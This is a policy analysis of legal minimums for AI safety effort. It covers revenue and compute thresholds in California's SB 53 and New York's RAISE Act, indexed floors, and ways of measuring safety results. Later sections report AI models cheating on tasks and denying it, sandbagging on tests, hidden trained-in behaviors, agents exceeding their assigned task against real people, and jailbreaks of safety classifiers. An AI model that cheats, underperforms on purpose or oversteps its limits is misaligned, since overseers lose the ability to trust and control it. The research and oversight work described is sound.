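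Much of the spike at 49 employees may come from companies under-reporting their headcount. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees to get around the law?* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022) recalculated company sizes from payroll records, which are harder to falsify than the headcount on a tax return, and the spike disappeared. The share of companies understating their headcount jumped from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. The share with a works council rose from about 25% to 60% when declared headcount reached 50, but barely changed when actual headcount did. Companies that understated their size grew as fast as the rest.

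Garicano and colleagues doubt that cheating explains their results, because companies near the threshold also used longer hours and invested more per worker. They report similar cost estimates from payroll data, since the estimates depend mostly on how much lower the curve is among larger companies. The 3.4% is thus open to dispute, but the payroll evidence is a good reason for AI regulators to measure a developer's size from records that it can't easily edit, such as a cloud provider's bills.

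### Size thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sorts AI developers by size. So does New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither law requires a set amount of safety effort, but a legislature that wanted to require one could reuse their size categories.

Both laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and SB 53 also includes developers that have started training such a model. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* defines these as developers whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A frontier developer whose revenue rises from $200 million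 to $2 billion in one year therefore keeps the lighter duties until that year ends.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's law originally applied only to models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute costs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the amended version adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A $1 million penalty would not be enough to enforce a safety minimum that cost $50 million to meet.

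The revenue threshold moves part of the law from regulating models toward regulating companies. This makes sense for a safety minimum because a company divides its chips among many projects, and some of its most important safety work, such as monitoring its own research agents, isn't tied to any one model. A minimum for each model would make a company meet the requirement several times when it trains close variants, and would give it a reason to stop each training run just below 10^26 operations.

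But revenue is a poor measure of danger. In 2020, the US securities regulator exempted many companies with under $100 million in revenue from the auditor's check, even if their floats were well above $75 million. It had in mind companies such as biotechnology firms that spend years developing a product before selling anything. An AI developer can also spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it has many customers, and until then it can use most of its chips for capability research. SB 53 may catch some of these developers through their backers, since Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* says "affiliates" could include major investors. A minimum based on research compute would catch the rest, but the inspector would have to measure total compute again.

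### Exemptions, tiers and splitting a company

Suppose the 20,000-unit minimum applies only to companies with at least 200,000 units of research compute. A company with 199,000 units can use all of them for capability research. If it grows to 210,000, the minimum leaves only 190,000 for capability research, and the company won't have more than it had before until it passes 219,000. It may prefer to stay at 199,000 or to underreport its compute.

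A legislature can remove this jump by phasing the minimum in, from zero at 100,000 units of research compute to 20,000 units at 300,000. Within that range, each extra unit of research compute raises the minimum by a tenth of a unit. Companies then have no strong reason to stop at a particular size, although the phase-in gives many more of them a slight incentive to grow less.

Exemptions can also be time-limited. The newly listed companies in GAO's figures keep theirs for at most five years. That would be too long for AI developers, because a company whose compute grows 2.5-fold a year has almost 100 times as much after five years.

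An exemption also gives companies a reason to split. A developer with 300,000 units could become two companies with 150,000 each and owe nothing, whereas without the exemption each would owe the minimum. SB 53 blocks the simplest kind of split by adding up affiliates' revenue. It would be harder to stop a developer from licensing its model cheaply to an independent company that collects the revenue from customers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that companies that only license or host other developers' models aren't frontier developers under New York's law.

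Companies splitting into subsidiaries doesn't seem to be the main cause of the French results. Garicano and colleagues found the same break at 50 employees among independent companies as among subsidiaries. The break was weaker when they combined each group's subsidiaries, which suggests that some groups had divided their staff to stay small. An AI developer would probably find it harder to split up than a French manufacturer, because a large training run needs thousands of chips working together.

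Small developers could instead share the fixed costs. Suppose 6,000 of the 10,000 units in the earlier example go into designing the tests and 4,000 into running them on one developer's models. Ten developers working separately would use 100,000 units. If they designed the tests together, they would use 46,000, or 4,600 each. Each developer would still have to test its own models, since a result for one model may not hold for another.

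A shared program needs rules about who pays and who approves the tests. If members can use the tests whether or not they contribute, each will want the others to pay. Members may also agree on tests that all their models pass, so an outside body should approve them. Large companies should not be able to meet their whole minimum by joining, because membership would replace research they could afford to do themselves.

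### How a fixed sum ages

Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. One developer's compute may grow faster or slower. If the middle developer's compute grew at the same rate, a minimum of 20,000 units would soon be a small part of its research. The last row shows a minimum fixed in dollars instead, assuming a unit of compute gets 30% cheaper each year.

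| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| Minimum of 20,000 units | 10% | 4% | 1.6% |
| Minimum fixed in dollars | 10% | 5.7% | 3.3% |

The dollar minimum buys about 41,000 units by the end, twice as many as at the start, but its share of the company's compute still shrinks because that compute grows faster than prices fall. If a chip shortage raised prices, the dollar minimum's share would shrink faster than the share of the minimum set in units.

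A fixed budget buys much more agent labor each year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. A budget of $30,000 would have paid for 100,000 answers at the earlier price and 75 million at the later one. However, capability researchers get the same discount, and safety experiments still need chips, whose price may not fall as quickly.

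Whether this erosion matters depends on what the minimum is for. If it covers a set of tests that always takes 10,000 units, it still covers them when the company is six times as large. But stronger models probably need longer tests, because an agent that can work for a day can do harm that a ten-minute trial wouldn't reveal. If the minimum must also cover general research, it has to rise, either by a new vote or by being tied to some other quantity.

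The effect of a fixed threshold also changes over time. More companies will pass $500 million in revenue as the industry grows, so a fixed minimum attached to that threshold would cover more companies but take a smaller share of each one's revenue. New York's original $100 million test could have covered fewer models over time, because the cost of 10^26 operations would eventually fall below $100 million as compute became cheaper. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that a state agency must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, but any update would still require the legislature to act.

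### Small developers with capable models

A minimum that takes all of a small developer's compute is effectively a ban. Such a ban would be hard to justify for most small developers, because they have too little compute to train the most capable models.

Some small developers may be more dangerous than their size suggests. A company can cheaply train a capable model on a stronger model's outputs, as DeepSeek did with V3. It may also have few assets to lose in court if the model causes a disaster. The usual case for exempting small companies from financial audits is weaker for AI developers, because false accounts at a small company mainly hurt its investors, while a model that helps someone make a weapon can hurt anyone.

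The fixed testing requirement should therefore depend on what a model can do, and the duty to fund general research should depend on the size of the company. California and New York already make a weak version of this distinction, since smaller frontier developers are exempt from the heavier duties but must still publish transparency reports. A developer with 20,000 units of research compute and a dangerous model would have to run the 10,000-unit tests, share the compute burden with others or keep the model unreleased. To identify such developers, a regulator could first require a short screening test. A 200-unit screen would use 1% of that developer's compute, and most small developers could then skip the full tests.

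## Indexed floors: evidence on tying a rule to spending, revenue, compute or capability

An absolute minimum shrinks relative to a growing company until a legislature raises it. An indexed floor rises without a new vote because the law ties it to a quantity that grows with the company or its models. This gives companies a reason to adjust that quantity to lower the floor. The best measurements of how much companies do this come from Japanese cars.

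### Cars that gained weight to meet a fuel rule

Japan sets easier fuel-economy targets for heavier cars. The target drops in steps as weight rises, so a carmaker whose model is just below a step can add a few kilograms and face a weaker requirement. *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (Ito and Sallee, 2018) found that carmakers added weight in response. According to E2e, an energy research group, the data cover ten years and two changes to the rules, and the cars cluster at the weights where the target drops.

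In an earlier draft, Ito and Sallee estimated that 10% of vehicles had bunched at these weights. They estimated that the added weight harmed other people, for example in crashes, at a cost of $1,500 for each car that gained weight, or $700 million a year. Heavier cars also use more fuel, which the rule was meant to save.

Carmakers respond to much weaker incentives too. R&D World describes work by Sallee and another economist, Joel Slemrod, on American fuel-economy labels, which round to the nearest whole number. A car that gets 24.5 miles per gallon can be advertised at 25, and carmakers make small adjustments to get a car up to the point where its rating rounds up, even though no tax or fine depends on the rounding.

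Carmakers benefited from a higher index under the Japanese rule, while an AI company under an indexed floor would want a lower one. Adding weight also changes the car itself, whereas an AI company would rarely want a worse model, so it would more likely change how its spending, revenue or test scores appear.

### Jumps and gradual schedules

The indexed schedule described at the start requires 5% of the first 100,000 units of research compute and 15% of everything above that. A simpler rule might require 5% of all research compute from companies with up to 100,000 units and 15% from larger ones, but a company's requirement would then jump from 5,000 units to just over 15,000 as it crossed the threshold.

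| | 15% of everything | 15% only above 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety effort owed at 100,000 units | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Safety effort owed at 110,000 units | 16,500 | 6,500 |
| Left for capability research at 110,000 units | 93,500 | 103,500 |

Growing just past the jump leaves the company with 1,500 fewer units for capability research, a drop similar to the one created by the exemption from an absolute minimum described earlier.

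The number of companies that stop at the threshold depends on how strongly they respond to cost. Suppose making capability research 1% more expensive reduces it by about 1%. With the jump, every company that would have chosen between 100,000 and about 167,000 units under a plain 5% floor stops at 100,000. With the gradual schedule, only those that would have chosen up to about 112,000 stop there, because the next unit carries a 15% obligation instead of 5%. Adding more brackets with smaller steps would reduce the number that stop.

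A jump also gives companies more to gain from slightly understating their size. A company with 101,000 units that hides 1,000 of them cuts its obligation from 15,150 units to 5,000 under the rule with a jump, but only from 5,150 to 5,000 under the gradual schedule.

### How the four indexes react

Capability spending, revenue, compute and measured capability usually grow together, but some ordinary business decisions move them apart.

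| What the company does | Capability spending | Revenue | Total compute | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buys the same number of chips at lower prices | Falls | Same | Same | Same |
| Moves chips from research to customers | Falls | Rises | Same | Rises more slowly |
| Finds a training method that needs half the compute | Same | Same | Same | Rises with the next model |
| Keeps its best model for internal use | Same | Same | Same | Rises only if inspectors test internal models |

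**Capability spending** tracks how hard a company is trying to build stronger models. Auditors can check the total against bank records and invoices, but they also have to decide which spending was for capability, perhaps using a broad definition like Westover and Sheffield's. *Publicly disclosing compute expenditure daily as a safety regulation*, a forum post, concedes that companies would have a reason to disguise spending on advanced AI as spending on other products, and proposes severe penalties for executives in response.

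A large group can also change the prices its divisions charge each other. Suppose a group's cloud division rents chips to its AI division, and the rule requires one dollar of safety spending for every nine of capability spending. Capability teams use 90 million GPU-hours. If the cloud division charges everyone the same hourly price, whether $3 or $1, safety teams must get 10 million hours. But if capability teams pay $1 an hour and safety teams pay $3, the group meets the floor with only 3.3 million hours. Tax authorities address similar problems by comparing internal prices with market prices. An AI regulator could avoid this one by counting hours instead of dollars.

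**Revenue** is the easiest index to verify, because companies already keep accounts that outside auditors check. But it tracks commercial success, so it is of little use for a developer that relies on investors' money or keeps its best model for internal use. It can also rise while capability work falls. In Dean and Larsen's illustrative reallocation, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. If revenue rose in proportion, a floor tied to it would become 2.7 times as high while the company cut capability work by 70%. A revenue index might suit a government that wants to raise money for safety research from companies that can afford it, but it matches safety effort to danger poorly.

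**Compute** is harder to disguise. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes it as an objective index that a regulator can estimate before training begins and that can be verified afterward. A floor tied to compute could therefore rise before a company starts a larger training run, which matters if the run itself is dangerous.

There is no agreed way to count training compute. According to the article, most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. The EU's AI Act also counts later refinement and the compute used to generate training data. If a law used the narrower count, a company could lower its compute count by moving work from pre-training into later stages.

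A floor indexed to compute also doesn't account for gains in efficiency. The article cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a company whose compute stayed constant for three years could train models as though it had 16 times as much, but its floor wouldn't rise. A regulator could multiply compute by an estimate of efficiency, but that estimate requires comparing models' performance, so the rule would again depend on capability tests.

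Danger also doesn't necessarily rise smoothly with compute. Early versions of GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model, could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 training operations. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from scoring that gives no partial credit. That may not matter much to a regulator, since a weapon design also either works or doesn't. The article recommends using compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with some way to update the threshold.

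**Measured capability** is the index closest to what a safety rule is about. Outside evaluators can run the tests, but to get an accurate score they need access to models the company hasn't released. They also have to decide how much compute a model may use on each question. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as ordinary users do. The same model can therefore be much more capable inside the company than in a test that uses little compute.

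Capability tests can also become too easy to register further improvement. CORE-Bench tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic, models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. When METR measured how long a task Claude Mythos Preview could handle, it could only report "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what its tasks could measure. A floor tied to either test would have stopped rising while the models kept improving. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) warned that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

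Even good capability tests produce results late, because the model has to be trained first. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has fully automated coding, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. A rule could set the floor based on compute before a training run, then correct it afterward based on the measured score.

### Two schedules proposed in 2026

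The AI Futures Project and ptd would both reach a floor of 25%, but by different routes. The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a pilot floor of 5% to 20%. In its fuller plan, the floor would rise from about 5% to perhaps 25% once the government has adjusted the publication rules and the work seems to produce safety progress without too much capability progress. Meanwhile, the government would learn to measure capability and use the measurements to adjust the percentage further.

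The group suggests using a combined score like the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), perhaps with more weight on risky abilities such as automating AI research. Some of the tests would be private so that companies couldn't train for them. The group expects companies to try to hold down their scores, including by having models deliberately underperform, but thinks auditors could probably catch this. The plan has no table for turning scores into percentages, so someone would have to judge when the pilot had worked and how much each rise in capability should add to the percentage.

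ptd names the score. The derivation of 25% by 205 ECI points starts with nuclear plants, which ptd says often put 20% to 30% of their capital costs into safety, at the low end. The midpoint is 25%. To find the score at which AI deserves similar treatment, ptd compares the worst nuclear disaster, Chernobyl, at $700 billion in damage, with what is arguably the most damaging AI attack, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in 2026, at roughly $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time scored 169.

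The last step converts damage into ECI points. A five-point rise in ECI used to go with a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, and ptd assumes that it also doubles the danger. Chernobyl did 117 to 233 times as much damage as the theft, which is about seven or eight doublings, so the matching score is between 203 and 208.

ptd admits that the assumption about doubling is heavily simplified, and the answer depends on it almost entirely. If danger doubled every 2.5 points, the matching score would be about 187. If it doubled every ten, the score would be about 241. The AI Futures Project's model puts AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks at 210, so on the slower assumption the requirement would arrive long after the systems it was meant for.

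The other inputs are weak too. The share of a nuclear plant's construction cost that goes to safety pays for known protections against a known hazard, so it is weak evidence of how much research an unsolved problem needs. The largest theft so far doesn't measure the worst that a model scoring 169 could do.

ptd doesn't claim that 25% is enough, and says that asking for it on the eve of such powerful AI looks like "a bad joke" beside plans that limit research to under 20% of compute. The case for it is that companies might actually agree to it, and that a commitment with a stated trigger would set a precedent. That is a reasonable defense of having a number, though not of this one.

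### Whether anyone can track capability well enough

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed attempt to measure a frontier company's progress from inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

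The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

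Unreleased models make it hard to maintain that Anthropic made one big step with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace, though Mowshowitz notes that someone could argue this from public models alone. However, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum comment with redrawn versions of METR's chart, finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits well.

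Epoch AI looked at the whole industry and found a different pattern. On three of its four measures, including the ECI, progress sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023. The best fit uses one line for ordinary models and another for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as fast. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise rate. Its result doesn't contradict METR's because the two describe different speedups. Reasoning models had already appeared during most of the period that METR used as its baseline.

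This would be a serious problem for a floor tied to the speed of progress, but it is less serious for one tied to the level of capability, as both 2026 proposals are. Such a floor depends only on the current score, so it rises sooner if progress speeds up. Suppose the floor rises in a straight line from 5% at an ECI score of 169 to 25% at 205. According to dprkay, the recent trend on METR's chart is 29 points a year. At that pace, the floor would reach 25% in about 15 months, compared with about 28 at the earlier pace. The company would owe the same share at each score, but faster progress would give it much less time to prepare.

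Small errors in the score also have little effect if the floor rises in a straight line with the score. dprkay notices two pairs of models in METR's data that seem to be different versions of the same model, with scores 1.6 to 1.7 points apart within each pair. An error of that size would change the floor by about 0.9 percentage points. If the floor instead jumped from 5% to 25% at a score of 205, the same error could change a company's floor fivefold.

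Comparisons between companies are harder. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate of the acceleration fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the second explanation is right, a floor tied to the ECI would require less of Anthropic than of a competitor whose models were no more capable but scored higher on benchmarks.

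Companies also pay a lot of attention to a number they report when it is close to a threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that in August Anthropic publicly described AI as speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered it plausible that the company exceeded two overall. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

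None of this shows that Anthropic deliberately understated the number. The company also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, and an honest estimate can easily fall just short of a round figure. But the public couldn't have known how close the estimate was to that figure without an outside evaluator who had read the private version. Publishing everything might not have resolved the question. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained uncertain how to weigh it.

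### Automatic formulas and periodic review

A legislature can write the schedule into law and let the percentage follow the index, or have a regulator reset the percentage from time to time. The formula adjusts faster. If the index rises 29 points a year, the straight-line floor would rise from 5% to about 21% between two annual reviews. A regulator would either leave companies at 5% for most of that year or have to guess the next year's progress. A formula also lets companies plan, since they know what a stronger model will cost them before they train it.

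The AI Futures Project argues that compute rules are also harder to abuse than judgments about risk. A compute percentage applies to every frontier company equally, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. If an official takes a bribe to ignore a violation, the violation is easier to prove than a biased judgment. A regulator would lose both advantages by setting a separate percentage for each company, but would keep most of the protection by setting a single schedule for all of them.

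Formulas fail when the index no longer measures what it did when legislators chose it. Tests saturate, algorithms improve, and a five-point rise in the ECI may no longer correspond to a doubling in task length. A capability formula is never fully automatic, because someone has to replace saturated tests and convert old scores to the new scale. These decisions raise or lower every company's obligation, and the companies will lobby over both.

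A rule can combine the two approaches. The formula would raise the percentage each quarter based on the highest score any of the company's models had reached, released or not, so that retiring a model wouldn't lower the floor. Once a year, a regulator would review the tests, the definition of safety work and the slope of the schedule. If the regulator missed its deadline, the floor would keep rising on the old slope. A company that wanted a lower floor would then have to persuade the regulator to act, which is harder than persuading it to delay.

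## Experiments on measuring AI safety results

A company can meet any of the floors described so far without making its systems safer, because these floors set requirements for effort, not results. An outcome requirement avoids this problem only if someone can measure the safety result, R, well enough to enforce a limit on it. The candidate measures of R fall into seven groups. The requirements in the table's last column are invented examples.

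| Result | What a tester measures | A possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misuse | Time, money or attempts needed to get dangerous help from a model | Outside experts fail to get it in 500 hours |
| Undesired behavior | Share of tasks in which a model cheats or deceives | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Detection of planted flaws | Share of deliberately flawed models that auditors identify | At least 90% |
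| Monitoring | Harmful actions missed, and false alarms | At most 1% missed |
| Security | Whether intruders get in or AI agents get out | No breach in a test by an outside team |
| Incidents | Harmful events in real use | Fewer than one per million hours of use |
| Research results | Progress on an open safety problem | A stated score on unseen data |

Outside assessors also estimate a model's overall risk, but those estimates are judgments that draw on several of these results.

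### Resistance to misuse

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, such as those for help with chemical weapons, and some add classifiers that screen conversations. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past these safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers by having people attack them. Each attacker looked for one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted a strategy as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five questions, it got answers at least half as detailed as those of a model without safeguards.

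| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| New single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| New two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The new designs look twice as secure, but the vulnerability counts are small. If the previous generation and the new single classifier were equally secure, the new one would still have two or fewer of their combined 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time by chance. The result also depends on who attacks. Participants in the bounty program found no strategy that got fully detailed answers to all eight questions from the two-stage system, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A later version withstood more than 1,700 hours of attacks.

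A misuse requirement needs a limit on refusing harmless requests, because otherwise a company could meet it with a useless model that refuses everything. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier system that faced an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai. The 2026 version flagged 0.05%. The index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) scores both failures to refuse harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones.

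An outcome requirement also has to name the harm. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a tester reports needing about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, but the expert time needed to get help with biological misuse rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. A ban on models that can be jailbroken would therefore have ruled out every system tested, while a minimum number of hours could have distinguished the more resistant models from the less resistant ones.

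Safety results could also be measured in money. FAR.AI, a research group, tested four leading models under identical conditions to find how much it costs to break their safeguards and reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that this cost under $300 each for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the attempts on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. FAR.AI also proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defenses that developers already use, which makes it hard for a company to argue that compliance is impossible.

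Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* instead gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For chemical weapons, this is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. The difference matters if the company notices and bans people who keep trying, but a determined attacker with many accounts could succeed against either model. A requirement for a low success rate per attempt would therefore also need a rule about detecting repeated attempts.

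### How often models misbehave

Some kinds of misbehavior are common enough to measure easily. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating. Most wouldn't admit it when asked. Gray Swan found that Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8% of runs on ordinary tasks. With 1,000 independent runs, a tester could measure an 8% rate to within about 1.7 percentage points.

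*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) examines whether a model's rate of misbehavior in a test predicts its rate in real use. The researchers took real conversations with an older model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. After the new model's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the rates. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

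The method predicted the direction of changes better than their size. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted a rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its estimates of the rates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst error was for a model that used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for the answer. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Under a legal limit of 10 per 100,000, the company would have released the model in good faith and then exceeded the limit more than threefold.

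Much of this error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably reduce. Outsiders can also use a version of the method without the company's records. When Williams and colleagues started from a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. An auditor could use this version to detect that a company's forecast was far too optimistic, but not to settle whether a rate was 8 or 12 per 100,000.

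### Safety scores that rise with capability

A company can improve its results on some safety tests by training a more capable model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how often this happened with the standard tests, or benchmarks, of the time. They combined 12 capability benchmarks into one score, much like a capability index, and measured its correlation with safety scores across 26 chat models. A correlation of 100% would mean that the two scores ranked the models identically.

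| Benchmark | What a high score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answering hard science questions, as a testbed for supervising strong models | 77.7% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
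| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A legal requirement based on any of the top four would reward capability research. A company could meet it with no safety effort, then describe the improvement as safety progress, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Scores on the bottom two tended to fall as models became more capable, so a company would have to work to keep meeting a requirement based on them.

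A benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate highly with model capability. If stronger models make fewer dangerous mistakes, the public benefits whatever the cause. But the same models may be more dangerous in ways the benchmark doesn't cover, so the score doesn't measure safety in general.

The 2024 models are long out of date, but later studies have found more problems with using one safety score in a law. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models differently, and some seemed to measure something else. For example, scores on one popular test of social bias tracked reasoning ability more closely than scores on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement may reflect a concept with several parts rather than a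 bad test, but a legislature would still have to decide which part it meant.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found an exploitable scoring rule in a benchmark that asks models to judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. A model that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models tested. The researchers also compared three benchmarks on the same 18 models and got three different rankings. Among the first seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between two kinds of safety (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared when they tested all 18 (+0.02). A regulator with only five or ten frontier developers to study could easily base a rule on a false pattern in so small a sample.

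Capability and safety aren't always linked. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general ability and their tendency to avoid dangerous actions. Lawmakers should therefore check whether a particular benchmark rewards capability before putting it in a law, and check again as models change.

The largest gap is in what the benchmarks cover. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 public benchmark questions, none of which tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. More than 60% of the questions relevant to regulation were about models making up facts. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed use single exchanges, though an agent may cause harm over hundreds of steps.

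### Finding flaws that researchers planted

Nobody can count the hidden flaws that auditors miss in a real model, so researchers can plant flaws and check how many the auditors find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. The researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

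The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary conversation and 58.0% with the best additional tool. That tool worked in more than 80% of attempts on models that had learned the behavior from written descriptions, but it helped much less with models that had learned from examples. Real flaws come from ordinary training and may resemble neither kind of planted flaw. A company that planted its own flaws for a legal test would have a reason to choose ones that are easy to find, so an outside body would have to plant them.

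Even a 58% detection rate would make a clean audit only mildly reassuring. If an inspector thought there was a 20% chance that a model had a serious hidden flaw, a clean audit would lower that chance to about 10%, assuming the audit never raised false alarms.

The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* describes a harder exercise. One AISI team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on certain tests than they could. Another team tried ten ways of identifying the sandbagging models. According to Jordan and Joseph, in *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, the second team classified only one of the five correctly.

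In the exercise, training a model on a single worked example from the test restored its full performance in every case. A regulator who mainly needs to know what a model can do could add this step to a capability test, though it didn't reveal which models had been deliberately underperforming, because the others improved too. The method requires permission to train the model, which outside testers often don't have, and it suits tasks with a clear correct answer better than open-ended ones.

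### Monitoring, security and incidents

A monitor is a system, often another AI model, that watches what AI agents do and flags harmful actions. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that AISI found one retired monitor missed 0.2% to 0.5% of harmful actions in standard tests and up to 23% in harder ones. A rule that allowed a monitor to miss at most 1% of harmful actions would therefore mean little unless it also specified who prepares the test and how much effort they put in.

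A monitoring requirement also needs a limit on false alarms. If a monitor checks 10 million agent actions a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, staff have 10,000 false alarms to review each day. They will probably start to dismiss alarms without looking closely, and the monitor's test score won't reflect this.

Security means keeping intruders away from a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and keeping AI agents inside the environment where they are supposed to work. An inspector can check whether a company has particular protections much more easily than whether a skilled attacker could defeat them, but even the list of protections to check for is unsettled. IFP recommends that US agencies develop consensus guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

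Testers have also had security failures. In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had gone beyond their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reviewed how it designs tests. A law that requires dangerous testing would also need security rules for the testers.

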